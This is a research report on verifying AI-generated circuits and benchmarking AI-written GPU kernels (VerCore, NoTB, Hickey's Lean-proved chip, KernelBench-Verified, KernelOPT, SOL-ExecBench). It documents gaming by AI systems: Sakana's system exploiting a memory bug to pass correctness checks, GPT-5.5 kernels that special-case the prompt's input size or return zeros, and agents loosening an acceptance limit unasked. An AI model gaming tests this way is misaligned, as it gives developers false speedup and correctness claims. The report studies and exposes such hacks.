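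Kimi K2.5 tried to build several accelerators at once and finished none. Moonshot announced K3's chip only two months after this benchmark appeared, but the two tasks are too different to show how much the models improved. Ten programs are too few to rank models with similar scores, so Opus's lead over GPT-5.4 could be chance.

### When the designer also writes the test

People prepared the correct answers for both benchmarks. In a real project, correct answers often don't exist yet, and the model that designs a circuit also writes its tests. Suppose a specification asks for a signal that goes high after three ones in a row. The customer wants the signal to stay high while more ones arrive, but the model interprets the specification as asking for a single pulse, so it writes a circuit that produces one pulse and a test that checks for one. The test passes with full coverage even though the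 circuit is wrong.

A correct circuit can also fail because the test is wrong. *VHDLSuite* (2026), on circuits in the hardware language VHDL, describes a test whose expected value had the wrong bits set. In the third round of repairs, the model found the mistake and corrected the value without changing the circuit, which then passed all 132 samples. The circuit would also have passed if the model had instead changed it to match the faulty test.

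One way to judge a test is to plant faults in a correct circuit and see whether the test rejects the broken versions. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) recommends this because a test can accept the correct circuit and still miss many broken ones. The method finds tests that check too little, but not tests based on a misreading of the specification. If the model has misunderstood the requirement about the three ones, its test will still get a perfect score by rejecting every broken version of the single-pulse circuit.

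Finding a misreading of the specification requires a second interpretation from someone else. For VerCore, the simulator Spike provided one. A reference model written by the same AI is much weaker evidence, and for the harder ChipBench modules, Opus wrote no correct reference model in ten attempts. The agent also must not have access to the reference. Cui and colleagues can run their agents in isolated containers to prevent them from finding and copying the reference design.

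A human-written reference model can have the same problem. *VeriSegue* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested AxCore, an open-source accelerator with its own software model. AxCore has a bug involving −65,536, the lowest number that fits in 17 bits. The highest is 65,535, so negating −65,536 gives a result that doesn't fit and wraps around to −65,536. The software model imitates the hardware's wraparounds, so comparing the two would not reveal the bug.

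He and colleagues instead compared AxCore with exact fractions, which represent the intended arithmetic. Their hardware fix recovered 47.8 percentage points of accuracy in an image classifier. They also tested Gemmini, another open accelerator, and found 53 cases in which built-in checks in the hardware code failed but Gemmini's reference simulator showed no error.

### Proving that two circuits agree

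Equivalence checking tests whether two circuits give the same output for every possible input. The tool connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds a comparison that outputs 1 if their results differ, forming a combined circuit called a miter. A SAT solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, then looks for an input that makes the miter output 1. If it proves that none exists, the circuits always agree. The solver doesn't have to try the inputs one by one, because each contradiction it finds can rule out a huge number of them. A successful equivalence proof would cover all the input pairs of Verkor's adder, of which the tests covered only a tiny fraction.

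Circuits with memory are harder to check because the tool has to consider every possible sequence of inputs. For example, one circuit might count up from 0 to 9 and signal at 9, while another counts down from 9 to 0 and signals at 0. Their outputs always agree even though their registers never hold the same number. To prove that the outputs agree, the tool has to find a relationship that holds at every clock tick. Here, the two counters always add up to 9. The tool shows that the relationship holds at the start and that each tick preserves it. If the circuits are complicated, the tool may fail to find such a relationship, in which case it gives no answer.

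Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, used equivalence checking to find designs that are probably correct when no trusted test exists. Models from four families (Claude, Gemini, GPT and Qwen) each wrote five versions of a circuit. The tool grouped the versions it could prove equivalent. The researchers counted how many families appeared in the largest group, then used official tests to check whether that group was correct. The table, calculated from their results, covers 70 specifications.

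| Families in the largest group | Specifications | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 19 | 18 |
| Three | 4 | 2 |
| Two | 11 | 9 |
| One | 36 | 15 |

Agreement among all four families is a strong sign that a circuit is correct, though it occurred for only 27% of the specifications. Agreement among three seems much weaker, but four cases are too few to be sure. In only one case did circuits from all four families behave identically and fail the official tests. Either all four circuits implemented the same misreading of the specification, or the specification didn't make clear what the tests expected. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes.

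Grouping the same circuits by their simulation results was less reliable and depended heavily on which model wrote the tests. When all four families agreed, the group was correct 84% of the time with tests by Gemini or GPT, but only 43% with tests by Claude. For one encoder, Claude's tests put 4 faulty circuits in the same group as 16 correct ones because no test input exposed the difference. Asking a model to judge the code was no better. Gemini approved 29% of the faulty circuits, while Claude approved only 3% of them but also only 14% of the correct ones. These models were fairly old (Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), so newer ones may write better tests.

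### One person, a fleet of agents and a chip

Formal proof can also compare a circuit directly with a mathematical statement of what it should do. Architect Labs used a proprietary formal engine for this kind of work on Redwood. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes another example, in which one person using consumer subscriptions directed a fleet of Claude agents from an empty repository to a chip submission in five weeks. The project covers application code, a compiler, a small program that switches between tasks, and the chip itself. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, reviewed none of the proofs, and no human wrote any of the RTL. The proofs, code and error record are public.

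In what Hickey calls the Salt method, he describes a goal in English, and the agents check it for gaps and contradictions before starting work. For each task, an agent then delivers a program or circuit, a formal specification, a proof that the two match, and tests. It also delivers a certificate, which restates the specification in simpler terms. Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, verifies that the certificate follows from the full specification. The certificate can omit parts of the specification, but everything it includes must follow from what the agents have proved. For a multiplier, the certificate could be one worked example.

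Five long-running agents divided the work into coordination, mathematics, the compiler, the chip and the collection of evidence. A second agent had to confirm each result, and an agent that used up its budget had to stop and report failure. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step of a proof, determined whether a proof was valid, so bad proofs could not harm the project as long as the kernel rejected them.

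The chip is very small, with cells that multiply and add one bit at a time. A switch connects the cells and reads each packet's destination from its header. Hickey published a theorem about such switches in 1990, and the proofs now include it. A RISC-V processor sits beside the cells. According to Hickey's public page for the chip, *Neural dataflow fabric*, the demonstration runs a neural network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. This network needs six multiplications, and its 308-cycle schedule takes 17 microseconds at the chip's 18 MHz. K3's small chip has to do tens of thousands of times more arithmetic per second.

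The path from the specification to the gates has four links:

1. The Lean kernel checks the proof that the emitted design meets its specification.
2. A SAT-based check in Yosys shows that the Verilog which the chip tools read matches that emitted design.
3. A miter checks the synthesis step.
4. Another SAT-based check shows that the resulting network of gates matches the Verilog.

The last three links don't use Lean because, in August, Hickey found no public, general-purpose tool for translating Verilog into a form usable in Lean proofs. Accepting these links means trusting Yosys and its solver, which are much larger programs than Lean's kernel. Three agents built the checkers, which disagreed twice during the project. The agents resolved both disagreements by comparing the files byte by byte.

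### How much of the chip has a proof

Only part of the chip went through all four links. The first version, which Hickey submitted on August 10, had 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). Of these, 288 (31.9%) came from designs that Lean had checked, and the other 614 from RTL that agents had written in the ordinary way. The share is higher in the RTL, at 352 of 966 (36.4%), because the RTL includes a fourth multiplier cell that Hickey had switched off and the synthesis software removed.

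The revised design in the paper has 1,468 flip-flops. Hickey does not say what share of them is proof-checked because he has not rerun the tool that traces each one to its source. But a drawing of the revised layout sorts the logic cells by author, and 12.9% of them come from the Lean-checked designs. The proof-checked share of the chip therefore seems to have shrunk, although the drawing counts gates as well as flip-flops.

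The proofs cover the multiplier cells and assume that the cells' inputs arrive on a particular schedule. The circuit that produces this schedule, the pin connections and the logic that joins the parts have not been proved correct. If the scheduling circuit sent a bit one cycle late, the cells could give wrong answers even though every proof about them was valid. The chip's page calls the unproved parts "hand-written RTL", which presumably means that Lean did not generate them, since agents wrote the code.

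One of the unproved parts had a serious bug. A user can send the chip a pulse that realigns its counters. If the pulse arrived just after the processor had finished a memory operation, the bus circuit repeated the operation and lost the next instruction. Agents tried the pulse at each of 121 clock cycles, and at 20 of them the processor repeated a completed write. A small repair on September 6 reduced that number to zero. By then Hickey had submitted two versions with the bug, and he could replace them only because the manufacturing run had not closed. According to the page, the project still has no standard simulation test for the complete chip.

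The repair led to a second problem, because the project then loosened one of its own acceptance criteria. In August, it had decided to accept at most one data signal that drives more than ten other gates. After the repair there were three, each driving 11 or 12. A default that the agents had proposed raised the limit to three. Hickey approved the chip, but nobody asked him about the limit. The excess is harmless because the signals have plenty of time to arrive, and the page records the change. But the Salt method requires fixed acceptance criteria so that nobody redefines success afterwards.

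### The error ledger and the hours

The agents also kept a ledger of mistakes that they or Lean had caught. It has 255 numbered entries from two weeks in July, all about the mathematics that Hickey worked on before the chip. They include outdated citations, formal statements with the wrong types, and measurements that an agent had applied too broadly. Hickey has classified only the first 78. No incorrect proof entered the record, as Lean's kernel guarantees, so the mistakes were in things the kernel cannot check.

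Hickey mainly concludes that formal proof, once a burdensome extra, now makes AI-assisted work faster. There is little evidence for this. He once measured the resources the proofs took relative to the rest of the work, but a second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52, and he withdrew the figure the same day. There is also no version of the project without proofs to compare it with. The project does show that a specialist can now produce a partly proved chip in weeks, which used to take a team years.

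Hickey, the specialist, worked 37 hours over almost five days near the end, or nearly eight hours a day. He first estimated 44 hours, but the agents found that the record had counted some of their automatic messages as his typing. In the chip and compiler repository, only about a quarter of the changes arrived during gaps of an hour or more without input from him. He notes that his results don't predict what a less experienced person, or a team, could do.

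### What a proof leaves open

No manufactured chip has come back yet. Tiny Tapeout, which puts many people's small designs on one chip to share the cost, closed this run on September 7 with 242 designs. It expects the chips on March 11, 2027, and plans to ship them about a month later.

Once the manufactured chips arrive, testing them will check things that the proofs don't cover. A proof treats each gate as a perfect switch that is either on or off. Real gates take time to switch, their supply voltage dips, and some have defects. Timing software checks some of these effects. The final design has 8 nanoseconds to spare in every 55-nanosecond clock cycle, so slow gates are unlikely to matter, and a user could also lower the clock rate. But some signals could arrive too early and overwrite a value before the next register has stored it. The margin against this is only 0.19 nanoseconds, and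 a slower clock would not increase it.

A working chip would not show that the specification is right either. Suppose Lean proves that an adder returns the sum of two 8-bit numbers, keeping only the lowest eight bits. Under that specification, 200 plus 100 gives 44. This suits a counter that is meant to wrap around, but in an image filter it would turn a bright pixel dark, and the designer would have wanted 255, the highest possible value. The proof is valid in both cases. Hickey's interviews and certificates can help a person notice the difference, but the person still has to know what the circuit is for.

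### Proofs for compilers and kernels

The same methods work for software. Hickey's compiler, about 5,000 lines of Lean, translates a small language into a small instruction set. For constructs that control the order of execution, the proofs show that the compiled instructions reproduce the source program's behavior step by step. This holds for every program that uses those constructs, while the nanoGPT run tested MiniTriton on one program. The guarantee stops at the instruction set and does not cover the chip's RISC-V processor, which comes from ordinary agent-written RTL, so a correctly compiled program could still run incorrectly on it.

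A GPU compiler would be much harder to prove correct. The proof would need an exact description of PTX and of how thousands of threads share memory, and it still wouldn't cover Nvidia's ptxas, which translates the PTX into machine code. Checking each compiled kernel against its source can be easier, because the checker handles only one program at a time.

Rounding also makes this difficult. In the common 16-bit format FP16, (2,048 + 1) − 2,048 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it to 2,048. Calculating (2,048 − 2,048) + 1 gives 1. Optimizing a kernel often means changing the order of additions, so an equivalence check that requires identical bits would reject many good kernels.

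A checker can instead treat the numbers as exact, but it may accept a bad kernel. Attention turns scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Good kernels first subtract the largest score from every score, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic. Without that step, a score of 89 produces a number too large for the 32-bit format, and the output becomes meaningless. A useful proof would have to show that no intermediate result overflows and that rounding errors stay within a limit. Kernel developers therefore still rely heavily on tests, some of which they hide from the model.

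## Controlled tests of kernels: correct answers and fair baselines

The usual test for AI-written kernels is KernelBench, a set of 250 programming tasks that researchers at Stanford and Princeton released in February 2025. In each task, a model receives a short PyTorch program and must write a faster version with the same output. The PyTorch program supplies the correct answers and the baseline for speed, so careless testing or a slow baseline can make a bad kernel look good. Researchers have found both problems, and after correcting for them, they found that the best published speedups were considerably smaller.

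### Three levels and one measure

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sorts its tasks by how many operations they contain. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, such as a multiplication followed by two simpler steps. Combining a sequence into one kernel can avoid several memory reads and writes. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks, including the image classifier AlexNet and a small GPT.

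The test harness runs the new program and the original on five random inputs, compares the outputs, and times both. The main score is called fast_p:

fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (all tasks)

Suppose a model writes correct kernels for six of ten tasks, with speedups over PyTorch of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 and 2.5. Its fast_0 score, the share of tasks with a correct kernel, is 60%. Its fast_1 score, the share with a correct kernel that is also faster than PyTorch, is 30%, and its fast_2 score, the share with a correct kernel more than twice as fast, is 10%. An implausibly high speedup on one task would hardly change these scores, because each task counts only once, however fast its kernel is.

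The first results were poor. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o1 beat PyTorch on 10%, 24% and 12% of the tasks at the three levels, and DeepSeek R1 on 12%, 36% and 2%. When models were given error messages and timings and could try again, the best scores rose from 12%, 36% and 12% to 43%, 72% and 18%.

KernelBench spread quickly because its tasks need no human-written solutions. Anyone can run it on a new model or a new GPU, and a developer can use the speedup as a training reward. *KernelBench v0.1*, a later announcement from Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, lists Cognition AI, Meta, METR, Nvidia, Prime Intellect and Sakana AI among its users.

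### How Sakana's speedups fell apart

Sakana AI, a start-up in Tokyo, announced its "AI CUDA Engineer" in February 2025. The system used language models to turn PyTorch operations into CUDA kernels and then evolve faster versions. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch.

Outsiders who examined the kernels could not confirm this. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user with spotting that some of them were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that by February 24 Sakana had admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and avoided the correctness check in a number of cases.

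The KernelBench developers describe a trick of this kind. The harness runs the PyTorch program, which leaves the correct answer in GPU memory. If the harness then releases that memory, the next program to allocate a block of the same size may get the same one, with the answer still in it. A kernel that computes nothing can return this block as its output and pass the test with a running time close to zero.

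Sakana's team rebuilt both the system and the test in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). The new system's average speedup was 3.13x on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2, but fell to 1.49x after the team removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that exploited flaws had measured speedups of 50x to 120x.

The team's own benchmark, robust-kbench, checks each kernel under several input settings and covers the backward computations used in training. The best forward kernels ran about 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, and backward kernels gained less. The team also timed some kernels on input sizes the system had not optimized for. Two simple kernels lost much of their speed advantage on those sizes, while a more complex one from an image classifier kept it.

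The Stanford group also revised KernelBench. The evaluation group METR had filtered out 43 tasks, some because their output barely depended on the input. For example, some tasks took the mean of a softmax's *n* outputs, which is always 1/*n* because the outputs add up to 1. The Stanford group repaired most such tasks and enlarged many others. The original ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, took 0.013 milliseconds on an H100, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could be much longer than the computation itself. The new version takes 6.97 milliseconds. The group also added a check against the hardware's speed limit and a tool for generating more varied inputs, but left that tool optional.

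### Seven models, one attempt at a time

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), published in July by a team from Meta and Stanford, sets a stricter protocol for the same tasks. The team tested seven models in May on Nvidia's H200. Each model received the standard prompt, which includes the code that generates the inputs, and wrote five independent kernels per task without feedback from compiler errors, test results or timings. The fastest correct kernel counted as the model's result for that task.

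PyTorch ran in its ordinary mode, one operation at a time. This favors the models, because torch.compile would already have combined many of the steps in Levels 2 and 3.

Zhang and colleagues removed three Level 2 tasks whose output is always zero, leaving 247 tasks. One of the three replaces every positive number with zero and later does the same to every negative number. No correctness test can reject a kernel that returns zeros directly on these tasks, because zero is the correct answer. GPT-5.5 did this and recorded speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times.

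### Letting PyTorch use the Tensor Cores

KernelBench uses 32-bit numbers. Such a number has one bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent, which sets its size, and 23 for the mantissa, which holds its digits. By default, PyTorch multiplies matrices of these numbers at full precision on the CUDA cores, although Nvidia's data-center GPUs since the A100 offer a faster way. In a format called TF32, the GPU keeps the sign and the exponent but rounds the mantissa to 10 bits, and the Tensor Cores can then do the multiplication. Near 1, neighboring TF32 numbers are 1/1,024 apart, so 1.0004 becomes 1. (Zhang and colleagues write of a "19-bit mantissa", but 19 is the total number of bits.)

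Neural networks usually tolerate this rounding, and the multiplication can run up to eight times as fast. One line of code turns TF32 on in PyTorch. Under the original protocol, a generated kernel could turn TF32 on internally, call Nvidia's cuBLAS library and run several times faster than PyTorch without containing a better algorithm. KernelBench-Verified therefore turns TF32 on in the baseline.

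### A ReLU kernel that did nothing

The other correction is to the inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard tests draw uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so no input is negative. They test each kernel on the original inputs and on the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They keep the input sizes the same because writing a kernel for one particular size is a legitimate way to make it faster.

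GPT-5.5's kernel for the ReLU task shows why the signs of the inputs matter. The kernel returned the input unchanged if the input was a matrix of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers, the size given in the prompt, and ran a real ReLU kernel for any other size. ReLU changes only negative numbers, and the test inputs had none, so every output was correct and the kernel scored a speedup of 374. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed the trick, since the correct output is then zero everywhere.

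The rescaled inputs catch more ordinary mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which takes only one pass through the data. Subtracting two nearly equal numbers can lose most of the accurate digits. For example, the variance of 10,000 and 10,001 is 0.25, but their squares are near 100 million, where 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so the formula can only return a multiple of 8. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and 0.236 on the tripled ones.

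Some wrong kernels still passed the tests. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 review the 453 kernels that passed all four tests and beat the corrected baseline. Both models flagged six of them. People then checked those six and judged two to be legitimate and four to be hacks.

One of the four, by Kimi K2.6, looks more like a simple bug. The task multiplies a 32,768 by 32,768 table of random predictions by a list of labels, each 1 or −1, and averages a penalty over the whole table. The kernel matched the labels to rows instead of columns. Each label still applies to 32,768 random predictions, so the average over a billion entries is almost the same, even if the numbers are negated or rescaled. Comparing the individual penalties would have revealed the error, but the task returns only their mean.

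Another of the four, a GPT-5.5 kernel for running products, is arguably not wrong. It stops multiplying once the product is exactly zero and fills the rest of the row with zeros, which is correct for all finite numbers. With random inputs between 0 and 1, the product becomes too small for the 32-bit format within about 150 of the 32,768 steps, so the kernel skips nearly all the work. Its 4.3x speedup does not carry over to other inputs, and the hidden tests miss this because they check only outputs, not times.

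### What one outlier does to an average

KernelBench-Verified summarizes speedups with a geometric mean: multiply the *n* speedups together and take the *n*th root. This suits ratios, because a kernel that is twice as fast and one that is half as fast cancel out. It also dampens outliers, though not completely. Suppose 99 kernels each run at 0.95 times PyTorch's speed and one cheating kernel scores 374:

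(0.95⁹⁹ × 374)^(1/100) ≈ 1.01

A single fake result has made a set of kernels that are 5% slower than PyTorch appear faster. The ordinary average speedup would be far more misleading, at 4.68, while fast_1 would be 1%.

Adding back the three tasks with constant output would have a larger effect, raising GPT-5.5's corrected Level 2 mean from 0.85 to about 0.98.

### From 1.43 to 0.88

GPT-5.5 had the highest speedup of the seven models. Its geometric mean speedup was 1.43 under the original protocol and 0.88 with both corrections. The two corrections mattered at different levels.

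| Tasks | Original protocol | With one correction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.37 | 1.17 (hidden inputs) | 0.90 |
| Level 2 | 1.67 | 0.88 (TF32 baseline) | 0.85 |
| All levels | 1.43 | | 0.88 |

At Level 2, the fair baseline removed 47% of the measured speedup and the hidden inputs only another 3%. Most Level 2 tasks contain a matrix multiplication or a similar operation, which TF32 accelerates. At Level 1, the hidden inputs alone removed 15%, because simple operations such as ReLU offer the easiest shortcuts. The fair baseline alone substantially changed the result for at least one of the seven models on 53 of the original 250 tasks, the hidden inputs alone on 29, and both on 6.

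No model reached a mean of 1 at any level. These are the overall results:

| Model | Mean speedup | Tasks solved | Faster than PyTorch | Less peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 61.5% |
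| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% | 63.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 61.9% |

GPT-5.5's mean speedup was below 1 even though it beat PyTorch on 131 of the 247 tasks, so some of its other kernels must have been very slow. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5 solved 83 of the Level 1 tasks instead of 99, and its mean speedup on that level rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The mean covers only solved tasks, so the kernels for the 16 tasks that dropped out must have run at roughly a sixth of PyTorch's speed on average. Many of those tasks involve adding up very long lists of numbers, which PyTorch already does well. A developer could keep PyTorch for them.

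### Is the corrected baseline fair?

The comparison is fair for someone who wants a faster program and can accept TF32, because turning TF32 on takes one line of code. It is probably too harsh as a measure of how well the models write kernels. The models wrote their kernels for the standard prompt, and the correction replaces only the baseline's timing, so a kernel that multiplies at full precision is compared with a baseline that uses less exact arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that the correction penalizes models that leave the multiplication to cuBLAS.

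Two of their case studies suggest that the effect is large. In one Level 2 task, PyTorch takes about 0.8 milliseconds to multiply two matrices and another 0.15 for four smaller operations. GPT-5.5 combined the four smaller operations into one kernel. Even if that kernel took no time, the speedup would be 0.95 / 0.8, or 1.19. Instead, GPT-5.5's version ran at 0.21 times the baseline's speed, taking about 4.5 milliseconds. Zhang and colleagues explain that the savings were small next to the multiplication, but small savings cannot make a program almost five times slower. Most likely, GPT-5.5's version still multiplied at full precision. In the other case, Gemini 3 Flash implemented a small network using PyTorch's own multiplication, with the weights stored in a different order. Its version ran at 0.26 times the baseline's speed, which the same difference in precision would explain.

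The team also repeated the whole test in BF16, a 16-bit format with 7 mantissa bits. PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores for BF16 by default, so they give neither side an unfair advantage. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.90 at Level 1, 1.63 at Level 2 and 1.12 at Level 3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also exceeded 1 at the two higher levels. Developers usually run large models in 16-bit or smaller formats, so this result may matter more in practice than the headline figure of 0.88. However, GPT-5.5 solved fewer tasks in BF16, and its share at Level 2 was 84.5% instead of 99%.

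### Faster is not always smaller

KernelBench-Verified also records peak memory, the most GPU memory a program reserves at any moment. A kernel that doubles the speed but triples peak memory may be useless for a model that already fills the GPU's memory.

Combining operations can save time and memory. PyTorch computed one version of GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, with seven kernels that each wrote a full intermediate result to memory. GPT-5.5's single kernel kept those results in registers, ran 8.5 times as fast and used 48% as much memory. TF32 made no difference because GELU involves no matrix multiplication.

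Such memory savings become rarer as the programs grow. GPT-5.5's kernels used less memory than PyTorch on 82% of Level 1 tasks, 64% at Level 2 and 36% at Level 3. Overall, 28% of its correct kernels used more. Gemini 3 Flash's rearranged network was also slower and needed 1.81 times the memory, because it stored extra copies of the weights.

Saving memory does not guarantee speed either. At Level 1, Gemini 3 Flash used less memory on 83% of the tasks but averaged only 0.28 times PyTorch's speed. The memory measurement counts the space a program reserves, while the speed of a simple kernel depends mainly on how many bytes it moves.

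### Agents that compile, time and revise

Engineers usually compile, measure and revise a kernel rather than write it in a single attempt without feedback, and so do the agents that companies use. Two other studies from 2026 tested such agents on KernelBench tasks.

*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia, 2026) reports tests of agents on 59 tasks that resemble the work of modern language models, with 40 attempts per task on an H100. When the agents wrote ordinary CUDA code, GPT-5-mini averaged 0.40 times PyTorch's speed, GPT-5 averaged 0.86 times and GPT-5.2 averaged 2.04 times. The agents then used a compact language in which a kernel takes 10 to 20 lines and a compiler fills in the details, and the averages rose to 1.27, 1.69 and 2.85. The weakest model gained the most, probably because it had lost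 many attempts to errors in complicated C++.

These figures exclude kernels that gamed the test. Including them would have inflated the speedups by a factor of up to 1.9. But the agents were allowed to compute in 16-bit precision as long as the inputs and outputs were 32-bit, so lower precision may account for part of the gain. The size of that part depends on whether the PyTorch baseline used TF32.

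*KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), a September study from Red Hat, provides a better comparison with KernelBench-Verified. It covers all 250 tasks on an H200, using an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 0.61 in the single-attempt test. The agent studies and profiles the code that torch.compile generates, then proposes, tests and times changes over up to five rounds. The baseline is torch.compile with its most thorough tuning, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, depending on the benchmark level.

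| Level | Speedup over torch.compile | With known precision changes set to 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.14 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

The middle column addresses the TF32 problem differently. Poddar and colleagues found 17 successful kernels that used TF32 or a 16-bit format, or that left the choice to Triton's default setting, and counted all 17 as no improvement. This is strict, since some of those kernels also contained real improvements. However, the team did not check the arithmetic of all the other kernels, so some that used lower precision may still count as improvements. The final test of each program can also accept rounding errors more than ten times as large as PyTorch's own, as long as none exceeds 0.005 or 0.1% of the largest output, whichever is greater.

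The agent beat torch.compile by more than 3% on 70 tasks, roughly matched it on 95 and fell back on it for the remaining 85. Each fallback counts as a speedup of 1, which makes an average below 1 almost impossible. If one kernel is twice as fast as the baseline and another is half as fast, their geometric mean speedup is 1. If the agent replaces the slow kernel with the baseline, the mean rises to 1.41. The rule is reasonable, since a user would discard the slow kernel too, but part of the gap between 0.61 and these results comes from the rule rather than from better kernels.

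The largest speedup, 88.6 times, came from a task that multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The baseline performs the full multiplication, while the agent's kernel only scales each row by one number. This is a real improvement that any programmer could use, although an engineer would probably not have written the full multiplication. This one task raises the Level 1 mean by about 4.6%. Only one Level 2 speedup exceeded 10 times, so the three tasks with constant output cannot have inflated the Level 2 mean much.

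All this took about 1,100 GPU-hours, or 4.4 per task. That is little compute for a kernel that will run on thousands of GPUs for months, but it is a lot for a typical task in this set, where the agent gained nothing.

The below-parity result therefore holds for single attempts at 32-bit kernels by the models of May 2026, but not for agents that can measure their work and discard failures. These agents beat the baseline on average, though most of the gain comes from a minority of tasks. None of the three studies includes a model released after May 2026. Moonshot's kernel contest included newer models, such as Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, and allowed them 24 hours, but it used only four kernels, which Moonshot chose itself, so its speedups are weak evidence of how those models would score in the three studies.

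The results also come from Nvidia GPUs, for which far more example code exists. In *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab trained a small open model to write kernels for AMD's MI350X. Training greatly increased the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct answers, but they were still not meaningfully faster than PyTorch.

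## Speed against the hardware's limit and inside real systems

A kernel's measured speedup depends on the baseline it is compared with. In KernelBench-Verified, turning on TF32 in the PyTorch baseline cut GPT-5.5's mean speedup at Level 2 almost in half. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from Amazon, where agents' kernels for Nvidia's B200 in November were 11.2 times as fast as torch.compile but only 4.47 times as fast as a stronger baseline. The stronger baseline accounts for a factor of about 2.1 in the gap between these speedups, and a difference in GPU clock rates accounts for the remaining factor of 1.2.

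Researchers can make such results more meaningful by comparing a kernel's running time with the shortest the hardware allows, or by putting the kernel into a complete system and measuring whether the system improves.

### The shortest possible running time

Nvidia's benchmark SOL-ExecBench, released in March 2026, takes the first approach. "SOL" stands for speed of light, kernel engineers' term for the shortest time in which a chip could do a job. To build the benchmark, a language model extracted 7,400 pieces of code from 124 AI models for text, images, audio and video (Lin, Modi and colleagues, *SOL-ExecBench*, 2026). The finished benchmark has 235 tasks for the B200: 94 single operations, 82 longer sequences, 33 tasks in 8-bit or 4-bit formats, and 26 from an existing benchmark of text-generation kernels. Most tasks come with 16 different input sizes.

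A tool called SOLAR derives the lower bound on each task's runtime from its PyTorch program. It counts the operations and the bytes that have to move, then calculates how long each would take at the chip's peak rates. As in the roofline model, the bound is the longer of the two times.

*SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example on an H100. The program multiplies 256 rows of 256 numbers by one weight matrix and the result by another, which takes 84 million operations. Two separate kernels would move 2.03 million bytes, because the first writes its result to memory and the second reads it back. The lower bound on their running time is 1.00 microsecond. A single kernel can keep the intermediate result on the chip and move only 0.99 million bytes, which takes about 0.49 microseconds. The arithmetic takes longer than that, so the bound for the whole program is the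 arithmetic time of 0.82 microseconds.

The counting has to be automatic because language models are unreliable at it. When asked for the bounds directly, Claude Opus 4.6 got 96% of KernelBench's single operations right but only 38% of the complete networks. In the current version of SOLAR, a model only translates the program into simple loops. The tool runs the translation to check that it gives the same output as the original program, and ordinary code does the counting.

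A kernel can still beat the bound. The 0.82 microseconds correspond to about 100 trillion operations a second, far less than the H100's Tensor Cores can do, so a kernel that rounded its inputs to TF32 could finish sooner. SOLAR also uses only the sizes of matrices, not their contents. For the KernelBench task with a diagonal matrix, it would count a full multiplication, although scaling each row of the other matrix is enough.

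For this reason, *D2K-Bench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, does not report SOL Scores. Its tasks include Muon, a method for updating a model's weights, and rewritten versions of Muon can run faster than the bound for the original PyTorch code. One likely reason is that Muon multiplies matrices by their own transposes. The result is symmetric, so a program needs to compute only half of it. Lin and colleagues treat any kernel that beats the bound as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound. This is useful because a kernel that skips the work would also beat the bound.

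The bound can also be impossible to reach, because it assumes that each number crosses the memory bus only once. A chip with limited cache may have to load some numbers repeatedly, and SOLAR can compute a bound that accounts for this. On KernelBench's single operations, PyTorch takes 4.3 times as long as the simple bound but only 1.9 times as long as the cache-aware one, so much of the apparent room for improvement may not exist.

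### From a bound to a score

The SOL Score combines the kernel's running time T_k, the baseline's time T_b and the bound T_SOL:

SOL Score = (T_b − T_SOL) / ((T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL))

Suppose the bound is 50 microseconds, the baseline takes 100, and a new kernel takes 60. The kernel is 10 microseconds above the bound and the baseline is 50 above it, so the score is 50 / (10 + 50), or 0.83. A kernel as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, one that reaches the bound scores 1, and an incorrect one scores 0.

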